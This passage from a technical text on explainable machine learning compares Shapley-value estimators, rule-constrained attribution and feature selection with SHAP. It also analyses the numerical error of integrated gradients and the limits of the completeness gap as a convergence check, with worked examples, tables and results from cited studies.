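
The best method depended on the model being explained. For a linear model with correlated features, a separate linear regression for each coalition was the most accurate, which makes sense because the conditional expectation of a linear model is linear when the features are Gaussian. After Olsen and colleagues added two products of features to the model, linear regression did poorly and methods that assumed a suitable distribution were clearly the best. These methods were also the most accurate in the nonlinear experiments with correlated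 features. Generative methods, which learn the distribution without assuming its form, were competitive at moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, a flexible regression for each coalition was more accurate than the generative methods.

All the simulated data were Gaussian, which favours methods that assume Gaussian data. For real data with an unknown distribution, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative method or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained.

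The methods also differ in when they need computing time. To explain the 250 predictions, the methods that generate inputs call the model up to 15,875,000 times. These calls took about 3 seconds of processor time for a linear model and 35 minutes for a slower additive model with interactions. Regression methods call the model only once per training row but can take a long time to train. A surrogate trained on every combination of coalition and row needs 254,000 rows for 8 features and 65.5 million for 16. Once trained, it explains new predictions quickly, so it suits applications with many predictions.

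### Too few data or the wrong assumption

Zhao and colleagues provide a way to analyse these errors that applies to marginal and conditional estimators alike. Let $\hat v_N$ be the value function estimated from $N$ rows, $\hat v_\infty$ what the same method would give with unlimited data, and $v$ the true conditional value function. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\bigl[\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)\bigr].$$

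The first bracket, called observation bias, comes from having too little data. The second, structural bias, comes from the method's assumptions, so adding more rows does not remove it. In the duplicated-feature example, the marginal method has a structural bias of +0.25 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_3$.

Avoiding assumptions can make the first error large. Suppose a model computes $10x_2$ from two independent features with averages of zero, and we want to explain its output of 10 at the input (5,1). If this input is the only one of 100 rows with $x_1=5$, an estimator that averages over exact matches uses only this row, so its estimate of the average output given $x_1=5$ is 10. It therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of about 5, when the correct value is 0.

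Zhao and colleagues measured both problems on boosted tree models for bike rentals and census incomes. The bike data include the temperature and the "feels like" temperature, which have a correlation of 0.99. Marginal methods and TreeSHAP gave the actual temperature much more credit, while a conditional surrogate gave the two similar amounts. The census data contained weekly working hours and the same quantity in minutes. Marginal methods and TreeSHAP gave all the credit to hours. The surrogate gave some credit to both, but in unequal amounts, so it also had an error.

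The surrogate also needed far more data. Marginal estimates changed little beyond 1,000 rows, whereas on the census data the surrogate still had a much larger observation bias at 10,000 rows. In another test, Zhao and colleagues added a pure noise feature that was usually near 0 but near 10 in one row in a thousand. When its value was near 10, the surrogate gave the feature substantial credit, even after training on the full dataset. Conditional attributions are therefore least reliable for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want to explain.

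### Inputs that never occur

The marginal value function can combine feature values that don't occur together, such as an age of 20 and 25 years of work experience. In the duplicated feature example, computing $v(\{1\})$ means evaluating the model at $x_1=1$, $x_3=0$ half the time, although this input never occurs.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how common such inputs are by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. The table gives the share of generated inputs that the classifier labeled as outside the data distribution.

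| Source of the absent features | Bike rentals | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Background rows (marginal) | 54% | 45% |
| A single baseline | 67% | 76% |
| A separate random row for each feature | 76% | 69% |
| Uniform random values | 87% | 90% |

The percentages depend on the classifier and its threshold, so the comparison between rules is more informative than the exact values. Taking all absent features from the same background row preserves their relationships with each other, which helps explain why the marginal rule did best. A single baseline did worse, so using one does not avoid the problem.

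Unrealistic inputs matter because training barely constrains the model's output on them. In the duplicated feature example, raising the output at $x_1=1$, $x_3=0$ by $c$ doesn't change the prediction for any real input. But it moves $c/4$ of credit from $x_3$ to $x_1$, so $c=2$ changes the marginal attributions from (0.5, 0) to (1, −0.5).

A dishonest developer could use this freedom to hide what a model does. The model would use a protected attribute for realistic inputs and a harmless feature for inputs that look artificial. People affected by the model would always get the discriminatory predictions, while the explanation would largely reflect the harmless behaviour. Slack and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2020. Computing the Shapley values exactly doesn't prevent it, because the marginal value function includes the misleading outputs. Conditional values reduce the risk, but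 only if the estimator rarely generates unrealistic inputs.

### Enforcing known rules

Some dependencies are exact rules, and a program can enforce them without estimating a whole distribution. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) extracts such rules from a database and uses them to restrict the inputs that a Shapley estimator evaluates. For example, if age determines life stage, a person aged 35 must be "middle" and cannot be "older".

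Lee and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant aged 35. KernelSHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When the rules were applied, life stage had an attribution of zero and age ranked first. The researchers evaluated every coalition with every background row, so sampling error does not explain the change.

Another test used an artificial model that depends only on whether age exceeds 50, except that it adds an arbitrary amount when age and life stage contradict each other. This addition never affects predictions on real inputs. Contradictions occurred in 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions. As the added amount grew, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age more often. A conditional estimator reduced contradictions to 4.8% of coalitions and was less sensitive to the added amount, but it still ranked life stage first for many inputs. RelShap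 produced no contradictions and always ranked age first.

The comparison with the conditional estimator reflects differences in estimation more than the choice of value function. With only these two features, drawing from all combinations that satisfy the rule gives the exact conditional distribution. RelShap's advantage is that it gets this distribution from the rule instead of learning it from data.

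The main objection to conditional values also applies to RelShap. For the duplicated feature, the rule $x_1=x_3$ leads to (0.25, 0.25), so the unused feature gets credit. RelShap removes only impossible inputs, not unlikely ones, so if features are correlated but every combination occurs, as in the AND model, it has no rule to enforce and returns the marginal values.

Lee and colleagues found that, on nine datasets, standard estimators broke at least one rule in 64% to 93% of coalitions on average, depending on the estimator and the set of rules. Enforcing the rules often changed the three highest-ranked features. Enforcement can also save time, because coalitions such as {age} and {age, life stage} become equivalent and RelShap needs to evaluate only one of them. But RelShap treats every rule as correct, and a rule it discovers in a small dataset may hold by coincidence, so users should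 check the discovered rules.

### Dropping features with small SHAP values

Many researchers average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can fail even if a feature's exact marginal Shapley value is zero for every real input. The counterexample uses data that lie in a ring and a function whose values elsewhere cancel the feature's effect within the ring.

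A smaller example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the data contain only the inputs (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), equally often, and the model is

$$f=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

On all four inputs, the output equals $x_1$. To explain the output of 1 at (1,0), we need four values. Both $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(\{2\})$ are 0 because positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel. For $v(\{1\})$, the program fixes $x_1=1$ and draws $x_2$ from the data. Half the time $x_2=0$ and the output is 1, and half the time $x_2=\pm1$ and the output is −3, so the average is −1. Since $v(\{1,2\})=1$, feature $x_1$ contributes −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is 1.

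The Shapley value of $x_1$ is also zero at the other three inputs. A researcher who relied on the averages would drop $x_1$ and keep $x_2$. But $x_2$ equals 0 both when the output is 1 and when it is −1, so it cannot replace $x_1$.

Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values adds unrealistic combinations to the inputs being explained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's Shapley value is then zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the function does not depend on that feature on any of them, including the real inputs. In the example, shuffling produces inputs such as (1,1), where $x_1$ has a Shapley value of −2, so the average absolute Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

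There is also a proven bound for values that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute Shapley value of feature $i$ over the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that does not use feature $i$ is less than $d^2\varepsilon$.

This bound is useful in practice only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. The constant function 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so with ten features the bound adds no information unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0025. Guaranteeing a typical difference of less than 0.1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. The average also includes shuffled inputs, so if real inputs make up only a small share, the difference on them could be larger.

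A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the distance between its output and the result it would approach with more samples. The proof does not require KernelSHAP's output to be close to the true Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the common practice of selecting features with SHAP safer, but they do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this task.

Shuffling tests whether the model's function uses a feature, which is only one meaning of relevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several others. A feature may be irrelevant because it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, because removing it leaves the best achievable prediction error unchanged, or because changing it in the world has no effect on the outcome. When features are correlated, a feature can be relevant in one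 sense and irrelevant in another. In the duplicated feature example, the model uses $x_1$, but $x_1$ provides no information that $x_3$ lacks.

The null-feature axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$, but Raskutti and colleagues point out that the converse doesn't hold. A feature can also get zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel, as in the four-input example. Nor does a nonzero value prove that a feature is needed. Suppose $x_1$ influences $x_2$, which influences $x_3$, which influences the outcome. Once the model has $x_3$, adding $x_1$ doesn't improve its accuracy. But $x_1$ improves predictions for coalitions without $x_3$, so it still gets credit when $v(S)$ measures predictive accuracy.

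When the goal is to simplify a model without losing accuracy, a more direct test is to retrain it without the feature and compare the errors. The result applies only to the type of model tested. For example, $x_1^2$ contains no information beyond $x_1$, but removing it can make a linear model much worse because the model cannot compute the square itself. Features should also be removed one at a time, with a new test after each removal. Either $x_1$ or its copy $x_3$ can be removed without increasing the error, but removing both loses the information they share.

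## Integrated gradients as a finite sum

A program approximates the integral in integrated gradients (IG) with a weighted sum of gradients at a finite number of points on the line from baseline to input. The error depends on the points' positions and weights, and on how abruptly the gradient changes between them.

### The algorithm

The program chooses numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ between 0 and 1, and weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that normally sum to 1. It then computes

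$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^m w_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')\bigr).$$

The source code of Captum does this in four steps:

1. Build the $m$ inputs $x'+\alpha_k(x-x')$, which are blends of the baseline and the actual input.
2. Run the network on all of them and compute the gradient at each.
3. Multiply each gradient by its weight and add up the results.
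4. Multiply each feature's total by $x_i-x'_i$.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all features, so $m$ steps take $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. By default, Captum processes all the blended inputs in one batch, which can use a lot of memory. It can also split them into smaller batches without changing the sum.

Sundararajan and colleagues used evenly spaced points with equal weights. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, and advised developers to check the sum of the attributions and add steps if the error was too large. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation, the library now uses 50 steps by default, with a more elaborate rule for placing them. The default baseline is zero for every feature. The library reports the completeness gap, which indicates the approximation error, only on request.

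### Five quadrature rules

Captum offers five quadrature rules. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the gradient for one feature along the line. The table gives each rule's points and its approximate error when $g$ is smooth. The last column shows the results of applying the rules with $m=5$ to $f=x_1^2x_2^2$, from (0,0) to (1,1). For both features, $g=2\alpha^3$, so the exact attribution is 0.5 each.

| Rule | Points and weights | Error for smooth $g$ | Attribution |
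|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $0,\frac1m,\dots,\frac{m-1}m$, each weighted $\frac1m$ | $-\frac{g(1)-g(0)}{2m}$ | 0.32 |
| Right | $\frac1m,\frac2m,\dots,1$, each weighted $\frac1m$ | $+\frac{g(1)-g(0)}{2m}$ | 0.72 |
| Midpoint | The middle of each step, weighted $\frac1m$ | $-\frac{g'(1)-g'(0)}{24m^2}$ | 0.49 |
| Trapezoid | $0,\frac1m,\dots,1$, each weighted $\frac1m$, but half that at both ends | $+\frac{g'(1)-g'(0)}{12m^2}$ | 0.52 |
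| Gauss–Legendre | $m$ points, closer together near the ends, with unequal weights | Falls faster than any power of $1/m$ | 0.50 |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the left and right rules and cuts the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules to a quarter. With ten steps, the right rule gives 0.605 and the trapezoid rule gives 0.505. The Gauss–Legendre rule, which TreeGrad-Shap also uses, is exact for this example with two points because $g$ is a polynomial of degree 3.

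### Why ReLU networks remove the advantage

In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off along the line. High-order rules are accurate when a polynomial can closely match the integrand, but no polynomial follows a jump well. The sum does not depend on where between two neighbouring points the jump falls, so a jump of size $J$ can cause an error of up to $J/m$ with the left and right rules, and up to $J/(2m)$ with the midpoint and trapezoid rules. For the Gauss–Legendre rule, the limit is about $0.8J/m$ in the middle of the line, where its points are furthest apart. These worst-case errors all shrink only in proportion to $1/m$.

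The small ReLU model from the first section, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, shows the effect. The table uses the baseline (0,0) and two inputs. The gradient jumps from (0,0) to (1,−1) at $\alpha=0.5$ for the input (3,1) and at $\alpha=1/3$ for (5,2).

| Rule | Input (3,1) | Input (5,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1.5, −0.5) | (3.33, −1.33) |
| Right, 5 steps | (1.8, −0.6) | (4.0, −1.6) |
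| Left, 5 steps | (1.2, −0.4) | (3.0, −1.2) |
| Midpoint, 5 steps | (1.2, −0.4) | (3.0, −1.2) |
| Trapezoid, 5 steps | (1.5, −0.5) | (3.5, −1.4) |
| Gauss–Legendre, 3 points | (0.83, −0.28) | (3.61, −1.44) |

For (3,1), the right rule evaluates the gradient at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Three of these five points lie beyond the jump, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. The left rule has only two points beyond the jump, so it gives 1.2. The trapezoid rule averages the two results to get 1.5, which is exact only because the jump falls in the middle of a step. For (5,2), the trapezoid rule is also inexact.

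The midpoint and Gauss–Legendre rules both have a point at $\alpha=0.5$, where the gradient does not exist. The results in the table use 0 for the gradient there, as software usually does. If it were 1, the Gauss–Legendre result would be (2.17, −0.72) instead of (0.83, −0.28), because the middle point has 44% of the weight.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial includes both inputs. For (3,1), it reports (1.5, −0.5) with the Gauss–Legendre rule, because an even number of points puts half the weight on each side of the jump. For (5,2), it uses 100 points and reports (3.3428, −1.3371), a completeness gap of 0.0057. The trapezoid rule with 100 steps would give (3.325, −1.33), a gap of −0.005, so Gauss–Legendre has no advantage here.

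In this model, every error scales both attributions by the same factor, because both gradients jump at the same place. In other models, the factors can differ. For $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.9)$, from (0,0) to (1,1), the exact attributions are (0.9, 0.1), but five right-hand steps give (1.0, 0.2). The first is 11% too high. The second is double its exact value, because $x_2$ affects the output only on the last tenth of the line.

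In networks with smooth activation functions, the gradient has no true jumps. But if it rises from 0 to 1 within a hundredth of the line, and the points are a fiftieth apart, the error is about the same as for a jump. High-order rules regain their advantage only once several points fall within the rise.

### Which axioms survive

If the program uses the same points and weights for every model, four of the five axioms hold at any step count. Linearity holds because gradients are linear in the model and the sum is linear in the gradients. A feature that never changes the output has a gradient of 0 at every point, so its attribution is 0. Symmetry holds because two features with interchangeable effects, equal values and equal baselines also have equal values at every point on the line, so their gradients are equal wherever they exist.

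Implementation invariance holds as long as no evaluation point lands on a kink, where a unit switches. At a kink, the computed gradient can depend on how the network is written. For example, $f=x$ is the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but if the software sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at zero, the second version's computed gradient there is 0 instead of 1. With five left-hand steps from 0 to 1, the first version gets an attribution of 1 and the second gets 0.8. A zero baseline makes this more likely, because the left and trapezoid rules evaluate the gradient at the baseline.

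The finite sum generally doesn't satisfy completeness. Its attributions add up to a weighted sum of the output's slope along the line, which equals $f(x)-f(x')$ only if the rule integrates that slope correctly. For (3,1), the gap is 0.2 with five right-hand steps, −0.2 with five left-hand steps and −0.44 with three Gauss–Legendre points. Unlike KernelSHAP's gap, which is always zero, IG's gap can therefore help detect numerical error, although it has limits.

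Rescaling all attributions by a common factor restores the total. This makes every row for the ReLU model exact, but in the uneven example it gives (0.83, 0.17), so the attribution to $x_2$ is still 67% too high. Rescaling also breaks linearity, because the factor differs from model to model.

Another way to get the right total is to credit each step with the change in the output across it. These changes telescope to $f(x)-f(x')$ at any step count. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses this approach to divide a language model's prediction among its layers. Each layer has its own stretch of the path, so the method doesn't have to divide a step's change among several features.

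A program needs a rule for dividing each change in output among the input features. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides it in proportion to the squared gradients. On the ReLU model, the gradients after the jump are 1 and −1, so the attributions approach (0.5, 0.5) as the number of steps grows, even though $x_2$ lowers the output. IDGI's attributions therefore have the correct total, but they are not IG values.

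This did not hurt IDGI on the insertion score, the usual benchmark for image explanations. The score measures how quickly a classifier recognises an image as its pixels are revealed in order of attribution, largest first. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, found that IDGI scored higher than plain IG on all ten classifiers they tested with 128 steps. IDGI was also more sensitive to the number of steps. On InceptionV3, an image classifier, going from 8 to 128 steps raised IDGI's score by 0.224 and plain IG's by 0.024.

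### Placing points where the gradient changes

Evenly spaced points are wasteful if the gradient is steady along most of the line. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, developed RiemannOpt to place them better. They start from the error of the left rule, which treats the gradient as constant over each step. If it actually changes at a rate $g'$, the sum misses a triangle whose area grows with the square of the step's length. The total error is therefore at most about

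$$\frac12\sum_k|g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2 .$$

This bound is smallest when more of the points lie where the gradient changes quickly. With many points, their density should be proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$, so if the gradient changes four times as fast on one stretch, the points there should be twice as close together. If all the change happens within a tenth of the line, the best placement reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

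To estimate $|g'|$, Swain and Singhi computed gradients at 128 evenly spaced points for 200 images and averaged the changes over all pixels. They used the points chosen from this estimate for all other images, so each model needs the extra computation only once. The gradient changed fastest at about $\alpha=0.1$, where the initially black image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

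They tested the method on InceptionV3 with about 40,000 correctly classified photographs. The table gives the completeness gap relative to the output change.

| Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

With 16 points, RiemannOpt reduces the gap by 43%, but with 128 it makes almost no difference. In every comparison available in the table, doubling the number of evenly spaced points reduced the gap more than moving them with RiemannOpt. For example, the gap is 0.374 with 32 evenly spaced points and 0.404 with 16 points chosen by RiemannOpt. RiemannOpt is therefore most useful when the user can compute very few gradients. Even 128 points did not bring the average gap below the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

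The benefit was larger for Blur IG, a variant whose path starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. The gradient changes mostly near the end of that path, and 16 chosen points matched 64 evenly spaced ones, which is the fourfold reduction that Swain and Singhi report.

RiemannOpt's points depend on the model, so linearity no longer holds if each model gets its own points. EXACTLINE, an earlier method, computes integrated gradients exactly for piecewise-linear networks, but Swain and Singhi estimate that it needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models.

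### How many steps different models need

The number of steps a model needs depends on how much its gradient changes along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues went beyond their general advice for a translation network, using 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. Later studies cover an even wider range of step counts.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies IG to a graph-based model of the Earth system, with the average climate as the baseline. Four steps accounted for a median of 96% of the change in the prediction, even for the points where the approximation was worst. The paper suggests eight steps for local use with a graphics card, and treats 64 steps, which account for 99.99% of the change, as the ground truth.

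*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) also found that few steps were enough. The method attributes an image classifier's output to its internal feature maps and combines the results into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "striped". The table compares 20 steps of the trapezoid rule with 300, for 200 images per concept.

| Network | Mean absolute difference | Rank correlation | Time, 20 steps | Time, 300 steps |
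|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.0002 | 0.9997 | 3 min 27 s | 23 min 43 s |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.0003 | 0.9999 | 2 min 16 s | 6 min 32 s |
| VGG16 | 0.0019 | 0.9985 | 2 min 28 s | 16 min 4 s |

These results do not show that 20 steps are enough for pixel attributions. The path starts at an internal layer, so only the later part of the network can make the gradient vary along it. The method also rescales the attributions to a fixed total before computing the scores, which removes any error that multiplies them all by the same factor. And the scores are sums over many attributions, so individual errors can cancel.

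Feature rankings often stabilize with fewer steps than the attribution values need. On InceptionV3, Singhi and Kumari measured an insertion score for plain IG of 0.129 with 32 steps and 0.135 with 128. For the same network, Swain and Singhi's gap fell from 0.374 to 0.066 over that range. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a study of adversarial text, found that the quality of the word ranking levelled off after 25 steps, while the detector that used the attributions kept improving, from an F1 score of 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100. A user who only needs to identify the most important features can therefore often use fewer steps than one who needs their exact attributions.

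*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on large language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap barely shrank beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less regularly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, needed even more for a classifier built on a 3-billion-parameter language model. They explained its uncertainty about one question relative to 128 other prompts, which served as baselines. They used 512 points for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five, so a single explanation took 73,216 gradients, not counting earlier attempts.

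Other language-model studies use far fewer steps. *LIG* (2026) typically uses the right rule with 32 steps to trace contributions within the layers of BERT, an older and smaller model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses seven, and reports how its main result, a difference in the similarity of attributions, depends on that choice:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
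| Difference | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With three steps, the measured effect would have been less than half as large. With four or more, the conclusion doesn't change, although the estimate still gradually decreases. A comparison like this is more informative than a general rule about step counts because it tests the result the researchers want to report.

Language models can need so many steps partly because of the zero baseline. Near it, the inputs are word vectors shrunk almost to nothing, which do not occur in training. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that gradients there are also large, so this part of the line dominates the integral. Evenly spaced points sample such a short stretch poorly unless there are many of them. More steps or a better quadrature rule would reduce the numerical error, but the problem the paper describes would remain even if the integral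 were computed exactly. In its example, IG gave too much influence to early words and obscured the decisive one, "Columbia". A different baseline might help with that.

### When one gradient is enough

For some networks, a single gradient gives the exact integral. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Its gradient is therefore constant along the line from a zero baseline, and the attribution is simply

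$$\mathrm{IG}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The formula fails for the ReLU model above because the model has a bias of −1. At (3, 1), the formula gives (3, −1), which sums to 2, but the output is 1. Without the bias, the output is 2 and (3, −1) is exact.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without bias terms. Removing the bias terms reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's first five guesses, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. In the ordinary networks, the one-gradient formula differed from IG by 79% to 98% on average. In the bias-free networks, the difference was at most 1.2%, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the numerical approximation of IG. The method requires a zero baseline and explains the score before the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It also can't explain an existing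 network that has bias terms.

### Random baselines and random points

A single baseline can be hard to justify, so some methods average IG over many baselines from the data. Computing a full sum for each one is expensive. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead draws a new baseline and a new point on the line for every gradient. Its exact value is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb E_{x',\alpha}\Bigl[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\Bigr],$$

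where $x'$ comes from the background sample and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Captum's version is called GradientShap and can also add random noise to the input. Despite the name, the exact result is an average of IG attributions, which can differ from the marginal Shapley values.

The estimate is unbiased for the given background sample, but random points are much less efficient than evenly spaced ones. For the ReLU model at (3,1) with the single baseline (0,0), each random point gives $x_1$ an attribution of either 0 or 3, with equal probability. The average over 100 random points has a standard deviation of 0.15, while the error of the trapezoid rule with 100 steps can't exceed 0.015. As with permutation sampling, halving the error takes four times as many draws, while the fixed rules need only about twice as many points.

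Drawing baselines adds more variance. Suppose half of the background rows are (0,0) and half are (1,0). The IG attributions of $x_1$ are 1.5 and 2, so its expected gradient is 1.75. A single draw has a variance of 1.19, of which 1.13 comes from the random point and only 0.06 from the choice of baseline. Using several fixed points for each baseline would be better here. If the attributions differed greatly between baselines but the gradient hardly changed along each line, the budget would be better used on more baselines.

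Achara and colleagues measured the error of expected gradients on four artificial medical questions. The output they explained was the share of probability, between 0 and 1, that the classifier left undecided between an answer and its alternatives. The table gives medians. The middle columns compare estimates with different numbers of samples, and the last column is the absolute completeness gap.

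| Baselines | Rank correlation | Relative difference in attributions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.995 | 16% | 0.065 |
| The same question without one test result | 1.000 | 4% | 0.014 |
| Zero | 0.984 | 34% | 0.643 |

The rankings are nearly identical in all three rows, but the attributions differ. The zero baseline has the largest error even though there is only one baseline to draw, so the error must come from the random points. This fits the finding in *Jacobian Scopes* that gradients near zero are large, because a few draws from that region can dominate the average. For the baselines in the second row, replacing random points with a dense IG sum reduced the gap to at most 0.00001.

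Random sampling also weakens the guarantee that the axioms hold. According to Hesse and colleagues, expected gradients with a single sample is guaranteed to satisfy only the null-feature axiom. As with permutation sampling, fixing the random seed restores linearity and implementation invariance, but symmetry can still fail. For $x_1x_2$ at (1,1), drawing the baseline (1,0) gives all the credit to $x_2$, and only an equal number of draws of (0,1) would balance it.

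Expected gradients is most attractive during training, when a program penalises undesirable attributions at every update and computing many gradients each time is impractical. Erion and colleagues argue that the noise averages out over many updates. Hesse and colleagues tested this by training small networks to predict mortality from medical data. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples per update to match the accuracy that a bias-free network achieved with one exact gradient.

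## The completeness gap as a convergence check

Exact IG attributions sum to the change in the output, so developers usually use the completeness gap as a stopping rule, adding steps until the sum of the attributions is within about 5% of the output change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on explaining changes in banks' loss forecasts, similarly recommends monitoring the gap and reducing it with more steps or a more accurate quadrature rule. The check takes little extra computation because it needs only the model's outputs at the baseline and the input. But the gap measures the error in the sum, and the errors in individual attributions can be much larger.

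### Why the gap is only a lower bound

Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be $(x_i-x'_i)$ times the gradient for feature $i$ at the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. The exact attribution is the integral of $g_i$, and the program returns a weighted sum, so the numerical error for feature $i$ is

$$e_i=\sum_k w_k\,g_i(\alpha_k)-\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

As in the proof of completeness, adding $g_i(\alpha)$ over all features gives the slope of the output along the line, $G(\alpha)$, whose integral is $f(x)-f(x')$. Adding up the errors therefore gives

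$$\sum_i e_i=\sum_k w_k\,G(\alpha_k)-\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i-\bigl[f(x)-f(x')\bigr]=\delta .$$

The gap is thus exactly the quadrature error for one function, the output's slope. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for right-hand sums and smooth models, and concludes that the gap is a reasonable proxy for numerical error. The same argument works for any evaluation points and weights, and for ReLU networks if the gradient exists at those points and almost everywhere else on the line.

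The triangle inequality limits what the proxy can tell us:

$$|\delta|=\Bigl|\sum_i e_i\Bigr|\le\sum_i|e_i| .$$

The completeness gap is only a lower bound on the total absolute error. Positive and negative errors can cancel, so the total can be large even when the gap is small. For example, five right-hand steps give the ReLU model at (3,1) attributions of (1.8, −0.6) instead of the exact (1.5, −0.5). The errors are 0.3 and −0.1, so the gap is 0.2 but the total absolute error is 0.4.

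Swain and Singhi acknowledge this limit but still find the gap helpful, because they expect very inaccurate attributions to have a large gap on average even after some cancellation. This argument is reasonable for comparing methods over 40,000 images, but weaker for a user explaining one prediction, who has only one gap to look at.

Even a large gap does not always mean too few steps. Swain and Singhi also tested Guided IG, a variant that chooses its path step by step to avoid steep gradients. Its relative gap fell only from 0.786 with 16 steps to 0.612 with 128, while ordinary IG's gap shrank more than tenfold. In practice, Guided IG's path depends on the number of steps, so adding steps also changes the integral being approximated.

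### A gap of exactly zero

Errors can cancel completely. Take

$$F=(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)^2+x_3$$

with baseline (0,0,0) and input (1,1,1). On the line between them all three features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient is $(4\alpha^2,-4\alpha^2,1)$ and the exact attributions are (4/3, −4/3, 1). One right-hand step evaluates the gradient only at $\alpha=1$ and returns (4, −4, 1). The first two attributions are three times too large, but the sum is 1, which is exactly the change in the output. One left-hand step returns (0, 0, 1), which also has a gap of zero and suggests that only $x_3$ matters.

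More steps would improve both results, but the gap is already zero. The slope of the output is $4\alpha^2-4\alpha^2+1=1$ everywhere on the line, and any rule whose weights sum to 1 integrates a constant exactly. A program that adds steps until the gap is below 5% would therefore stop at its first attempt.

Perfect cancellation is unusual, but attributions often have opposite signs. In an example from Captum's documentation, a small classifier's 40 input attributions sum to −0.063, while their absolute values sum to 0.71. The completeness gap, which the documentation calls the "approximation error", is 0.00014, or 0.2% of the output change. The actual error in the attributions could be larger, since errors in the positive attributions may offset errors in the negative ones.

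Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, consider large opposing attributions a flaw in themselves. They trained a classifier on points that form two interlocking half-moons. The output is almost the same for every point in a half-moon, but IG gives some points a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the other. They therefore propose a further axiom that the absolute attributions must sum to the absolute change in the output.

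This objection concerns the exact values, so adding steps would not resolve it. The axiom is also too strong to require of every model. The function $x_1-x_2$ has the same output at (0,0) and (1,1), yet integrating the gradient along any path from the first point to the second gives attributions of (1, −1). The ratio behind the axiom is still useful as a warning, because a small gap is weak evidence of accuracy when the absolute attributions add up to many times the output change, as in Captum's example.

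### Checking the rule against exact values

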